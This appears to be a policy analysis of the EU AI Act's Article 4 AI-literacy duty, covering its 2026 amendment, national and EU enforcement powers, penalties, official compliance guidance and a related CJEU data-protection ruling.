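# Can Vague AI Literacy Duties Be Meaningfully Enforced?

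## What does EU law require of organisations whose staff use AI?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages over several years. Most of its obligations depend on how much harm a system could do. The Act bans a few uses outright and places heavy requirements on a list of "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers organisations that supply AI systems or use them in their work, whatever the level of risk. It requires them to take steps to address what their staff know about AI, which the Act calls AI literacy. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, no other jurisdiction has a binding duty of this kind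 across its whole economy.

The EU rewrote Article 4 in the summer of 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures that support its development. Both wordings are vague, which raises the old regulatory problem of how a public authority can tell whether an organisation has complied and what it can usefully do about one that has not.

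### Who owes the duty, and whose literacy counts

The duty applies to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is any person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Both definitions are in Article 3, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 changes did not change them. Private use is excluded, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer, but a two-person accountancy that drafts client letters with the same chatbot is. The Act also covers a firm outside the EU if its system's output is used in the EU.

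The Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the opportunities, the risks and the harm AI can cause. The definition does not specify what people must learn or how to measure it. It includes "affected persons", meaning people on whom someone else uses an AI system, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. An organisation only has to take them into account when it decides what its own people need.

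Those people are the "staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems" on the organisation's behalf, so they can include people who are not employees. The law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* gives contractors as an example of the "other persons", and Interface adds service providers.

If an insurance office buys licences for a chatbot, the company that sells the chatbot is the provider and owes the AI literacy duty to its own staff. The office is the deployer and owes the duty to the clerks who write with the chatbot, as well as to the agency temp and the freelance translator who use it on the office's account. The knowledge these people need is fairly modest. They should know that the chatbot can invent facts in fluent prose, that client data does not belong in it without permission, and whom to ask when something looks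 wrong.

A bank with a credit-scoring tool has a harder job because several groups deal with the system on its behalf. Its loan officers read the scores, its analysts set the cut-off, and an outside call centre may explain refusals to customers. A loan officer needs to know roughly what the score is based on, which applicants it tends to be wrong about, and when to overrule it. The applicants are affected persons, and the bank does not have to train them.

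### What changed in the wording

The original Article 4, reproduced on the *Article 4* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, required organisations to see to it that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, though only "to their best extent". The amended version, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Between the two versions, the Commission proposed removing the duty from firms altogether.

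| | Original Article 4 | Commission's proposal | Amended Article 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Applied from 2 February 2025 | 19 November 2025 | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Commission and Member States | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and Member States |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, to their best extent | Encourage firms to take such measures | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
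| Level to aim at | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient" | None |

The final text keeps the obligation but drops the "sufficient" standard, the reverse of what the Commission wanted. That standard was vague, but it let an inspector ask whether staff knew enough for their work. Under the amended wording, an inspector would first ask what the employer has done.

The list of things an organisation must take into account has not changed. It covers the technical knowledge, experience, education and training of the people concerned, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. In the new version, what an organisation must do depends mostly on this list. An organisation that has done nothing is plainly in breach, but one is not in breach merely because its loan officers are poor at reading scores. A bank that shows its loan officers the same ten-minute video about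 chatbots as the rest of its staff is a less clear case. An authority could argue that the bank ignored the context of use, and the bank could reply that the video was a measure and that it supported some development of AI literacy. Interface reads the article strictly, holding that firms must choose proportionate measures and have a reasoned basis for the choice. That reading is sensible, but neither "proportionate" nor "reasoned" appears in the article.

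The amended Article 4 also requires the Commission and the Member States to support and facilitate the efforts of providers and deployers, particularly small and medium-sized firms. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance on the Act's official information platform. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of Member State representatives, must adopt recommendations that set out common objectives and take account of European competence frameworks such as DigComp, the EU's general description of the digital skills citizens need. The recommendations are addressed to the Commission and the Member States, so a firm that departs from them breaks no rule, though an authority might well use them to judge whether a firm complies.

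### How the change came about

The amendment is part of a wider campaign to lighten EU digital rules. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal of 19 November 2025, the European Commission called the literacy duty an "unspecified obligation". It argued that the duty was ineffective because a single solution could not suit all types of provider and deployer, and that it cost firms money, especially small ones. The Commission also said that literacy should be a strategic priority for firms with or without the threat of a penalty. It left in place the training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems.

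Cost savings were a large part of the reason for changing the literacy duty. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the change would save businesses €222.75 million, more than half of the €429.5 million a year that the AI amendments together might save at most. That estimate was for the Commission's proposal, which would have left firms with no literacy duty, so the version that became law presumably saves less.

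The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA backed the change to the literacy duty. The European consumer organisation BEUC and, in a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities opposed it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors asked legislators to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Taylor Wessing counted the change among the most controversial parts of the package, but also noted that many organisations found the original duty needlessly prescriptive. Critics therefore faulted the original duty both for prescribing too much and for specifying too little. These complaints are compatible, because a firm can resent having to act at all and also resent not being told how much action is enough. Only the second complaint calls for clearer instructions, and the Commission had heard it often. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document*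 (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reported that stakeholders across the digital rules had often wanted clarity about how to apply them more than new wording. Niestadt found that small and medium-sized firms likewise asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, and none of the changes that Niestadt lists concerns literacy. Parliament's two lead committees, by contrast, voted on 18 March for a text that kept a duty on firms to support the improvement of their staff's literacy. The vote was 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) describes the article as a central point of contention at that stage. The full Parliament took the same position on 26 March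 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Negotiators for the EU institutions reached a compromise on 7 May, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

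The legislators explain their reasons in recital 8, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They kept most of the Commission's reasoning but softened it. They wrote that stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit all types of provider and deployer. They repeated the Commission's points that the duty burdened smaller firms and that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". They dropped its claim that the duty was ineffective.

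The strongest of these reasons is the burden on small firms, which is real, though the recital gives no figures for it. The objection to a uniform solution is weaker, since the original Article 4 already required each organisation to fit its measures to its own people and systems, so a bakery could have complied by doing far less than a bank. The remark about strategic priority is not an argument against a legal duty, since the law requires fire exits even though firms should care about fire safety anyway.

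### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

The Act has a second, more specific provision for high-risk systems. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight of these systems to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. At the bank, these are the officers who check the scoring tool's results and can override them.

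Article 4 concerns the measures an organisation takes, whereas Article 26(2) concerns the person assigned to oversight. If the officer in charge of oversight cannot interpret the score, the bank has assigned the wrong person, however many courses it has paid for. An officer who understands the tool but has no authority to overrule it does not qualify either. The word "necessary" is still open to interpretation, but Article 14 comes fairly close to describing what the job requires. It obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

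Article 26(2) does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the obligations for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems of a type and model already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps an old scoring tool may stay outside the provision for longer. Until December 2027 the bank has to meet only Article 4. It must take the scoring tool and the applicants into account when it chooses its measures, but it need not make sure that any particular loan officer is competent.

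### Effort, result, and four ways to write a rule

Lawyers in continental Europe distinguish a duty of effort from a duty of result. A doctor normally has a duty of effort, so she must treat the patient with proper care but does not breach her duty merely because the patient fails to recover. A haulier who undertakes to deliver a parcel has a duty of result, so having tried is little defence if the parcel does not arrive.

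The original Article 4 was already a duty of effort, because it included the words "to their best extent". The legislators overlooked this in recital 8 when they described stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amendment therefore removed the target of firms' efforts and the requirement that those efforts be their best, rather than turning a duty of result into one of effort. Article 26(2) is much closer to a duty of result.

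A duty of effort can still be strict. Courts regularly find doctors liable for careless treatment, and they can do so because experts can judge a doctor's conduct against settled medical practice. AI literacy has little settled practice so far, which explains much of the difficulty with Article 4. Better wording alone would not solve this problem.

Duties of effort and duties of result differ in what a firm owes. The legislator separately decides how much the firm must work out for itself, and regulators have four main techniques for this. A restaurant kitchen can illustrate all four.

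| Technique | What the law fixes | In a restaurant kitchen | For AI literacy it might be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed rules | The exact action | Keep the fridge at 5°C or below | Every user takes a four-hour course each year |
| Outcome standards | The result, by any route | No salmonella in a sample of the food | Nine in ten users pass a set test |
| Principles-based regulation | A broad standard of conduct, which the firm must first interpret | Handle food with proper care for the people who will eat it | Staff know enough for the work they do |
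| Management-based regulation | A process of analysis, planning and record-keeping | List the points where food could become unsafe, plan checks, log them | List who uses which AI system, plan training, record and review it |

Inspectors do different work under each approach. They can check the fridge rule in seconds with a thermometer. The outcome standard requires a laboratory test, but the result leaves little to argue about. Under a principle, the inspector has to decide what proper care would have meant in this kitchen and defend that judgement if the owner appeals. Under the management-based approach, she reads the plan and the log, and mainly worries about whether the cooks follow the plan.

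Article 4 belongs mostly in the third row. The original version was a principle in pure form. The amended version leans a little towards the fourth, since it asks for measures and for attention to people and context, but it leaves out the parts that make a management-based regime checkable: the article contains no obligation to write a plan, to keep records or to review whether the measures worked. (The Commission's guidance touches on records, without the force of law.)

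### Why lawmakers left the wording open

Article 4 applies to very different firms. According to Eurostat figures cited by Interface, one in five EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was 55 per cent among large enterprises, 42 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Romania. Firms also use AI in different ways. Interface compares an accountant using a chatbot with an operator overseeing a credit-scoring model, who need different knowledge and judgement.

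Any single detailed rule would suit some organisations badly. A four-hour course wastes the time of a florist who asks a chatbot for slogans, but is far too little for a credit officer. Legislators could write separate rules for each sector and type of system, but that takes years, and the systems change faster. An outcome standard would need a reliable test of literacy at work, and Interface reports that a recent systematic review found validated tests only for students and general populations. Since neither detailed rules nor an outcome standard was workable, an open standard was almost the only option for a single article covering the whole economy.

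Article 4 leaves each firm to decide what its staff need to know about AI, whether they are florists or credit officers. If there is a dispute, the authority or a court decides. A large bank has lawyers and trainers to help with this, but a small firm does not, so the open wording can burden most the firms that the legislators meant to spare. For this reason, they also required the Commission to publish examples.

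### When enforcement is meaningful

According to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*, national market surveillance authorities, which supervise compliance with the AI Act, oversee the literacy duty, and national law sets the penalties. An authority and penalties on paper are not enough for meaningful enforcement.

A breach must be recognisable, meaning that two competent inspectors with the same facts should usually agree on whether one occurred, and the firm should have been able to work out the answer beforehand. The amended Article 4 meets this test for a firm that has taken no measures, but it is far from clear whether the bank with its ten-minute video is in breach.

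A breach must also be likely enough to be detected. Breaches of a literacy duty are hard to spot because ignorance leaves little evidence. A clerk who forwards a figure invented by a chatbot may never learn that it was false, and neither may the customer. Authorities depend on inspections, complaints and accidents, and a very large number of firms are in scope.

Finally, the consequence of a breach must change how people use the system at work. If the fine is smaller than the price of decent training, paying it is the cheaper option. A large fine can make up for a low chance of discovery, up to a point, but not for a breach that nobody can define. Faced with a heavy penalty and an unclear duty, a cautious firm will buy whatever looks best in its records, and its loan officers may go on reading the scores as before.

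## Who supervises the duty, and what happens to a firm that breaches it?

The Article 4 duty applied from 2 February 2025, but national authorities could supervise and enforce it only from 3 August 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. The Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force a week earlier, so no authority could enforce the "sufficient level" standard while it was law.

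It is unclear whether an authority may still penalise a firm for doing nothing about AI literacy in 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray reported in May 2025 that the European Commission's only written answer on past breaches was that the prohibitions had applied since February 2025. That answer concerns the banned uses of AI and leaves the literacy duty open. A firm accused of an old breach would presumably argue that the milder wording should apply.

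### Who may investigate

Each Member State appoints its own market surveillance authorities, and Germany has divided the work among several. The bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, gave 2 August 2025 as the deadline for national implementing laws. Germany published its act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 28 July 2026, almost a year late. Under the German act, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, supervises the AI Act unless the law names another authority. BaFin, the financial supervisor, supervises AI systems directly connected with the regulated business of the firms it oversees. The federal states supervise their own public bodies.

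At a German bank, BaFin would check whether loan officers understand the scoring tool. The Bundesnetzagentur would be responsible for a chatbot the press office uses to draft announcements, because that system has no direct connection with lending. The bank probably runs one training programme for all staff, so two authorities could judge the same programme. An insurance broker who writes to clients with a chatbot answers to the Bundesnetzagentur, because the act does not put brokers under the financial supervisors.

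The AI Office, part of the European Commission, also supervises some firms. The amended Article 75, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, gives it sole authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include systems in regulated products and many of those that financial institutions provide. The AI Office supervises the providers of the systems it covers, and deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. A company that built both a chatbot and its model therefore deals with the AI Office over its own staff's literacy, while the broker who bought licences deals with a national authority.

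### What an authority may demand

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act complain to the authority. In Germany the Bundesnetzagentur runs a central complaints office, which forwards each case to the responsible body, and the act provides for complaints that are sufficiently precise and reasoned. A customer can rarely write such a complaint about AI literacy. She may notice a strange sentence in her broker's letter, but she cannot know whether the clerk who sent it had any training. Employees do know, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, so employees are probably an authority's best source of cases.

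Authorities get their investigative powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, which the AI Act extends to AI systems and to the firms that provide or deploy them. An authority may open an investigation on its own initiative, demand documents and information, inspect without notice and enter business premises. In Germany, officials may enter only during business hours unless there is an urgent danger.

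An authority investigating AI literacy would work mostly by letter, asking which AI systems the firm uses, who works with them and what the firm has done to teach those people. Article 4 does not require firms to keep records, so a firm can truthfully reply that it has none, and the authority would then have to visit and ask.

### Whether an authority may order training

Legislators wrote the 2019 regulation with goods such as toys and toasters in mind. If a toaster gives electric shocks, an inspector can make the manufacturer repair, withdraw or recall it. But a clerk's excessive trust in a chatbot is not a defect in the chatbot, so at first sight it is doubtful whether the same powers can support an order about staff training.

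The argument in favour starts from Article 74 of the AI Act, which extends every reference to an "economic operator" in the 2019 regulation to include deployers. Article 14 of that regulation empowers authorities to require an operator to end non-compliance, which the regulation defines as a failure to meet any requirement of the legislation concerned. An employer that has taken no AI literacy measures fails such a requirement, even if nothing is wrong with its software.

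The argument against is that nearly all the remedies concern the product. Article 74 only replaces "product" with "AI system". The corrective steps in Article 16 of the 2019 regulation include bringing a product into compliance, withdrawing it, destroying it and attaching warnings to it. The AI Act's own procedure, in Article 79, covers systems that present a risk and ends with their correction, withdrawal or recall. If the authority then restricts the system and notifies other countries, it has to indicate whether the problem is a prohibited practice, a defective high-risk system, a faulty standard or a breach of the transparency rules, and the list does not include literacy.

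The general power in Article 14 still looks like a sound enough basis. Most deployers have no product to withdraw, so extending the regulation to them would have had little point if it could never apply to their conduct. Article 79 is a poor basis unless the system itself presents a risk.

Any such order would have to be modest, since the amended Article 4 sets no level of literacy and leaves the choice of measures to the firm. An authority could probably tell a bank to adopt, within two months, measures covering how its loan officers use the scoring tool, but it could hardly prescribe eight hours with a certified trainer. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that Article 4 does not require standardised training or external certification.

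Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can back its orders with periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A provider with a worldwide annual turnover of €365 million averages €1 million a day, so it could owe up to €50,000 a day until it complied.

German authorities have a similar but smaller power. Under the country's general law on administrative enforcement, federal bodies can threaten and impose a coercive payment, normally up to €25,000, and repeat it until the addressee obeys. The new act is written on the assumption that BaFin will use coercive measures, and under section 11 a bank that objects or sues must obey in the meantime. These payments penalise disobedience to an order, not the original breach. A firm that ignored Article 4 for three years and then trained its staff as soon as an authority ordered it to would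 owe no coercive payment.

### Whether a breach carries an EU fine

Commentaries contradict each other on whether Article 4 falls under one of the AI Act's fine tiers, but Article 99, as amended, is fairly clear on this.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Listed duties, including those of deployers of high-risk systems (Article 26) and transparency (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% |
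| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Any other breach, including Article 4 | Whatever national law provides |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The middle tier covers only a fixed list of provisions, which does not include Article 4. Article 4 instead falls under Article 99(1), which requires Member States to set penalties and other enforcement measures for "any infringement" of the Act. These must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may include warnings and non-monetary measures.

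Under the third tier, a firm that invents a training log when an authority asks for one risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, but if it admits that it trained nobody, it faces only what national law provides.

The one exception concerns companies that the AI Office supervises. Article 75c subjects any infringement by these companies to the €15 million or 3 per cent tier, even if Article 99(4) does not list the provision infringed. A company with a turnover of €2 billion that runs a chatbot on its own model could in principle be fined up to €60 million for neglecting its staff's AI literacy.

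Article 26 will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. From then on, a bank that assigns an untrained officer to oversee its scoring tool will breach a duty in the middle penalty tier, and an authority could fine it without relying on Article 4.

### What national law adds

Germany has set no fine for a breach of Article 4. Section 15 of the act in the Bundesgesetzblatt lists the breaches that Germany adds to the EU tiers, with fines of up to €50,000. They include withholding documents from an authority, omitting a required assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, refusing to explain a decision to the person it affects, and breaching some of the reporting duties of bodies that certify AI systems. Article 4 is not on the list, and German law permits an administrative fine only for conduct that a statute has already defined as an offence, so authorities cannot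 fine a firm for breaching it. Section 17 exempts public bodies from fines even for breaches that the act and the EU tiers cover.

Germany can reasonably argue that it complies with Article 99(1), even though a literacy duty without a fine is hardly dissuasive. The article covers enforcement measures as well as fines, and section 11 lets the authorities investigate and issue orders. If the Commission thinks this is too little, it can raise the matter with Germany. Until then, a German firm that breaches only Article 4 risks an order, and a coercive payment if it disobeys.

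The Dutch government has chosen a different arrangement in its draft bill, which would make the AFM, the Dutch conduct authority for financial markets, responsible for AI literacy at the firms it licenses, mostly advisers and lenders. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold their licences from the central bank, which would presumably supervise their literacy. In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), a letter of 11 June to the finance minister, the AFM assessed whether it could carry out the bill. It wrote that the bill also regulates sanctions for breaches of the rules it will supervise, but gave no amount for literacy breaches.

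The bill gives the AFM no power to publish warnings, measures or sanctions under the AI Act, and the AFM objected strongly. It has such powers under Dutch financial law and finds that they contribute a great deal to effective supervision. Publication matters even more when a duty is vague. If the AFM sanctions an adviser for giving staff a single ten-minute video, thousands of other advisers can learn from the decision that this is not enough, but only if it is published.

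### Literacy as an aggravating factor

Authorities may seldom pursue Article 4 on its own. At a public event in 2025, a commissioner of the Irish regulator said that a literacy failure would probably count as a mitigating or aggravating factor in a wider case under the AI Act, according to Ropes & Gray. The Commission's published answers similarly described enforcement as more likely where a breach resulted from a lack of appropriate training and guidance.

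Article 99(7) supports this approach. When an authority sets a fine, it has to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and how far the firm was responsible, given its technical and organisational measures. Suppose a company publishes a deepfake without the label that Article 50 requires. The authority could reduce the fine if the company had taught its marketing staff about labelling and one of them forgot, or increase it if nobody in the department had heard of the rule.

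Treating poor literacy as an aggravating factor in a wider case avoids most of the difficulty of defining a sufficient effort, because the authority already has a clear breach and needs only to compare a careful firm with a careless one. The authority also doesn't have to inspect firms where nothing has gone wrong. But many firms in scope have few other duties under the Act. A broker whose clerks draft letters with a chatbot has no high-risk system and may never publish a deepfake, so it may never face a wider case in which poor literacy could count against it. A single official's remark, made before the amendment, is also weak evidence of what 27 countries will do.

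### Claims by customers and consumer groups

A customer who suffers a loss may go to court instead. The law firm CMS warned in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* that affected parties could sue over failures of literacy, and Ropes & Gray noted that such claims were possible even before public supervision began. The AI Act does not itself grant compensation for a breach of Article 4, so claimants have to rely on national law.

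The Bundesnetzagentur considers that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results, and therefore advises organisations to keep good records of their measures. Its view does not bind the courts, but a judge may find it persuasive.

Article 4 would often add little to a claim for damages. If a broker's clerk passes on a chatbot's false statement that a policy covers flood damage, the broker is liable to the client under their contract, whether or not the clerk was trained. Training matters more where there is no contract. German tort law lets an employer avoid liability for an employee's wrongful act by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, and an employer that has done nothing about AI literacy will find this hard to prove. The claimant must still show that the employee's mistake caused the loss.

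Consumer organisations can also take firms to court. Article 110 added the AI Act to the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies sue traders on behalf of consumers. This addition has applied since 27 July 2026. A body that asks only for an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost money, but it would still have to persuade a court that untrained staff harm consumers collectively. That would probably require many similar mistakes at the same firm.

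### How often a firm could expect a review

The Dutch regulator AFM has about 6,600 licence holders: some 6,300 advisers and intermediaries, 190 investment firms and funds, 85 consumer lenders and 60 mortgage lenders. Its budget for 2025 to 2028 includes four full-time posts for the entire AI Act. The AFM now considers this an underestimate and expects to need more from 2027, but has not said how many.

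The calculation assumes that each post provides 200 working days a year. It also assumes that a quarter of that time goes to literacy, because the AFM sorts its main new tasks into four groups and literacy is one of them. Reviewing a firm is assumed to take two days, enough to send a letter, read the reply and write a short conclusion, and no firm is reviewed twice before every firm has been reviewed once. The last column also assumes that one licence holder in five uses AI. This is the Eurostat share for EU firms with at least ten employees and may be wrong for small advisers.

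| Scenario | Reviews a year | Years to reach all 6,600 firms | Years to reach 1,320 AI users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four posts, a quarter of their time, two days per review | 100 | 66 | 13 |
| The same, with five days per review | 40 | 165 | 33 |
| Eight posts, a quarter of their time, two days per review | 200 | 33 | 7 |
| Four posts, all their time, two days per review | 400 | 17 | 3 |

The last row is unrealistic, because the same four people must also deal with prohibited practices, transparency and credit models, set up a reporting point for incidents, and coordinate with other regulators. The last column is optimistic too, because the AFM does not know exactly how many licence holders use AI in ways the Act covers and would first have to find them.

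A firm that was reviewed once every 66 years on average, and fined €50,000 each time, would pay an average of about €760 a year. The €50,000 figure is the German maximum for other breaches, used here as an illustration. A real authority would often miss the breach or issue only a warning.

Supervisors do not choose firms at random, however, so review rates can differ widely from the average. If the AFM confined its 100 annual reviews to the 335 lenders, investment firms and funds, it would review each of them about every three and a half years, often enough for a compliance department to take notice. The advisers, who make up about 95 per cent of the licence holders, would then hear from the AFM only after a complaint or an incident.

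Some Member States were slow to set up any system of supervision. Only eight had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would be their single contact point, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The AI Office can impose the heaviest penalties for a breach of Article 4, but its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That unit works on the most capable models, and the AI Office is unlikely to give priority to the training of a chatbot company's sales staff.

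### Cases so far

No Article 4 case, opened or closed, appears to have reached the news by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none exists. Supervision was only four months old, and in the Netherlands the AFM cannot begin until the law formally designates it. The AI Office must publish the decisions that end its proceedings, including findings of no breach, and name the companies, but Article 75d does not require it to announce new investigations. Member States must report the fines they impose to the Commission each year, but need not report warnings or orders. A German order to train staff could therefore remain private.

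## What would count as proof of compliance?

There is no published decision on Article 4, so a firm cannot look up what evidence has satisfied an authority. It has the wording of the article and official advice on it. An inspector would probably base her questions on the same advice, because there is little else to compare a firm's answers with.

### What the authorities recommend

The European Commission published questions and answers on AI literacy in May 2025 and updated them on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment entered into force. The 2025 version describes a minimum of four steps. A firm should give its people a general understanding of AI, including which systems the firm uses, establish whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of its systems, and base its measures on that analysis, taking into account its staff's knowledge and the context of use. Some answers are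 very short, such as the one on employees who write advertising copy with ChatGPT, whom the firm should tell about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning false statements that a chatbot presents as fact.

The Commission was more definite about what firms do not need. They do not need a certificate, an AI officer or a governance board, and they do not have to measure what their employees know. They "can" keep an internal record of training and other guidance. But only giving staff the instructions for use will often not be enough. People with a degree in AI normally need no further measures, although the firm should still check that they know its particular systems and the legal and ethical issues.

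Asked whether it would share a rubric for testing compliance, the European Commission promised more examples and further updates instead. Its public repository of examples held more than 40 programmes from firms and public bodies by May 2026. The Commission checks the entries only for transparency and reliability, and a firm that copies one is not presumed to comply. In its updated answers, the Commission still says that national authorities could impose penalties, according to the business site 9am.works.

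Under the 2025 answers, firms had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy but did not have to find out what level their staff had reached. The amendment resolved this mismatch by dropping the required level.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, has already adapted its advice to the amended Article 4. It recommends three steps:

1. Identify needs. The firm lists who develops, operates or uses which AI system, for what purpose and with what risks.
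2. Design measures. The firm fits them to its role, to people's training and experience and to the context, and sets goals and responsibilities.
3. Record, evaluate and update. The records cover the type of measure, its content and duration, and who took part. The firm checks whether it met its goals and offers refresher training when the systems or their uses change.

The regulator lets the firm choose its measures but expects the decisions to be "plausible and understandable", which presumably means that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning. It also suggests, but does not require, that training start with the basics of data and AI, move on to the firm's own systems and their legal classification, and then cover particular roles.

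The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets out a four-step cycle in which a firm identifies its needs, sets goals, carries out measures and evaluates them. Its February 2025 guide, *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid*, advises firms to begin with the register of data processing they already keep under data protection law. They can then survey what staff know and repeat the survey every year to see whether the measures helped. In the guide's university example, a lecturer who prepares teaching material with generative AI should understand that it can be biased or wrong. Personnel staff who use an online profiling test to select students for a prestigious programme need to know more about its risks, because the result can matter a great deal to the applicants. The authority describes its plan as a first structure and expressly not as a checklist.

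*Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid*, the second guide from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published in October 2025, is more demanding. It calls for concrete, measurable goals, closer attention to systems that act with more autonomy, and internal documentation of the approach and of progress. When the authority asked organisations about their AI literacy work in April 2025, only a small share of those that replied were monitoring their progress. It assumed that many respondents were front-runners, so the typical Dutch firm probably had even less evidence to show an inspector.

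| An inspector might ask for | Commission (2025) | German regulator | Dutch data protection authority | Does Article 4 require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list of AI systems and their users | Partly, within the minimum steps | Recommended | Recommended | No, but complying without one is difficult |
| Reasons why the measures suit the staff and the context | Within the minimum steps | Recommended | Recommended | The firm must take these factors into account but need not write down its reasons |
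| Training records | Optional | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| An evaluation of results | No duty to measure employees' knowledge | Recommended | Recommended, for example by yearly survey | No |
| A certificate | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | No |

### Which parts are binding

Only Article 4 itself binds firms. It requires them to take measures and to consider the staff, the context of use and the people affected. Everything in the middle three columns of the table is advice, including the steps the Commission called a minimum. National authorities do most of the supervising, and neither they nor the courts have to follow the Commission's answers.

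The Dutch guides are also limited because they predate the amendment and still refer to a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Their publisher coordinates Dutch oversight of algorithms and AI, but lenders and financial advisers would answer to the AFM, which could take a different view.

Advice can still affect a case, because an authority would find it hard to penalise a firm that had followed the authority's own published steps. A firm that had ignored them would need another way to explain how it took its staff and systems into account.

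Article 26(2), the stricter duty for high-risk systems, will get firmer guidance than Article 4. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue formal guidelines. Member States must take these guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. Article 4 is not on the list, so firms will have only the Commission's practical examples and the Board's recommendations to help them comply with it.

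### How courts judge "appropriate" measures

Data protection law has had a similarly open duty for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. The main ruling on that word is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 14 December 2023). According to the commentary *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), it was the first judgment to deal specifically with these requirements.

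In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computer system and that personal data from it was on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One claimant asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals might misuse her data. The agency produced documents about its precautions. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU court which side had the burden of proof.

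The Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself show that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, so organisations must reduce the risk of leaks but need not eliminate it. The Court added that organisations must be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if the law required them to prevent every leak.

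But the agency had to provide that proof. The Court based this on Articles 5(2), 24(1) and 32(1) of the GDPR, which it read as requiring an organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. It also reasoned that organisations have a stronger incentive to prevent leaks when they bear the burden of proof, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what had gone wrong inside the organisation.

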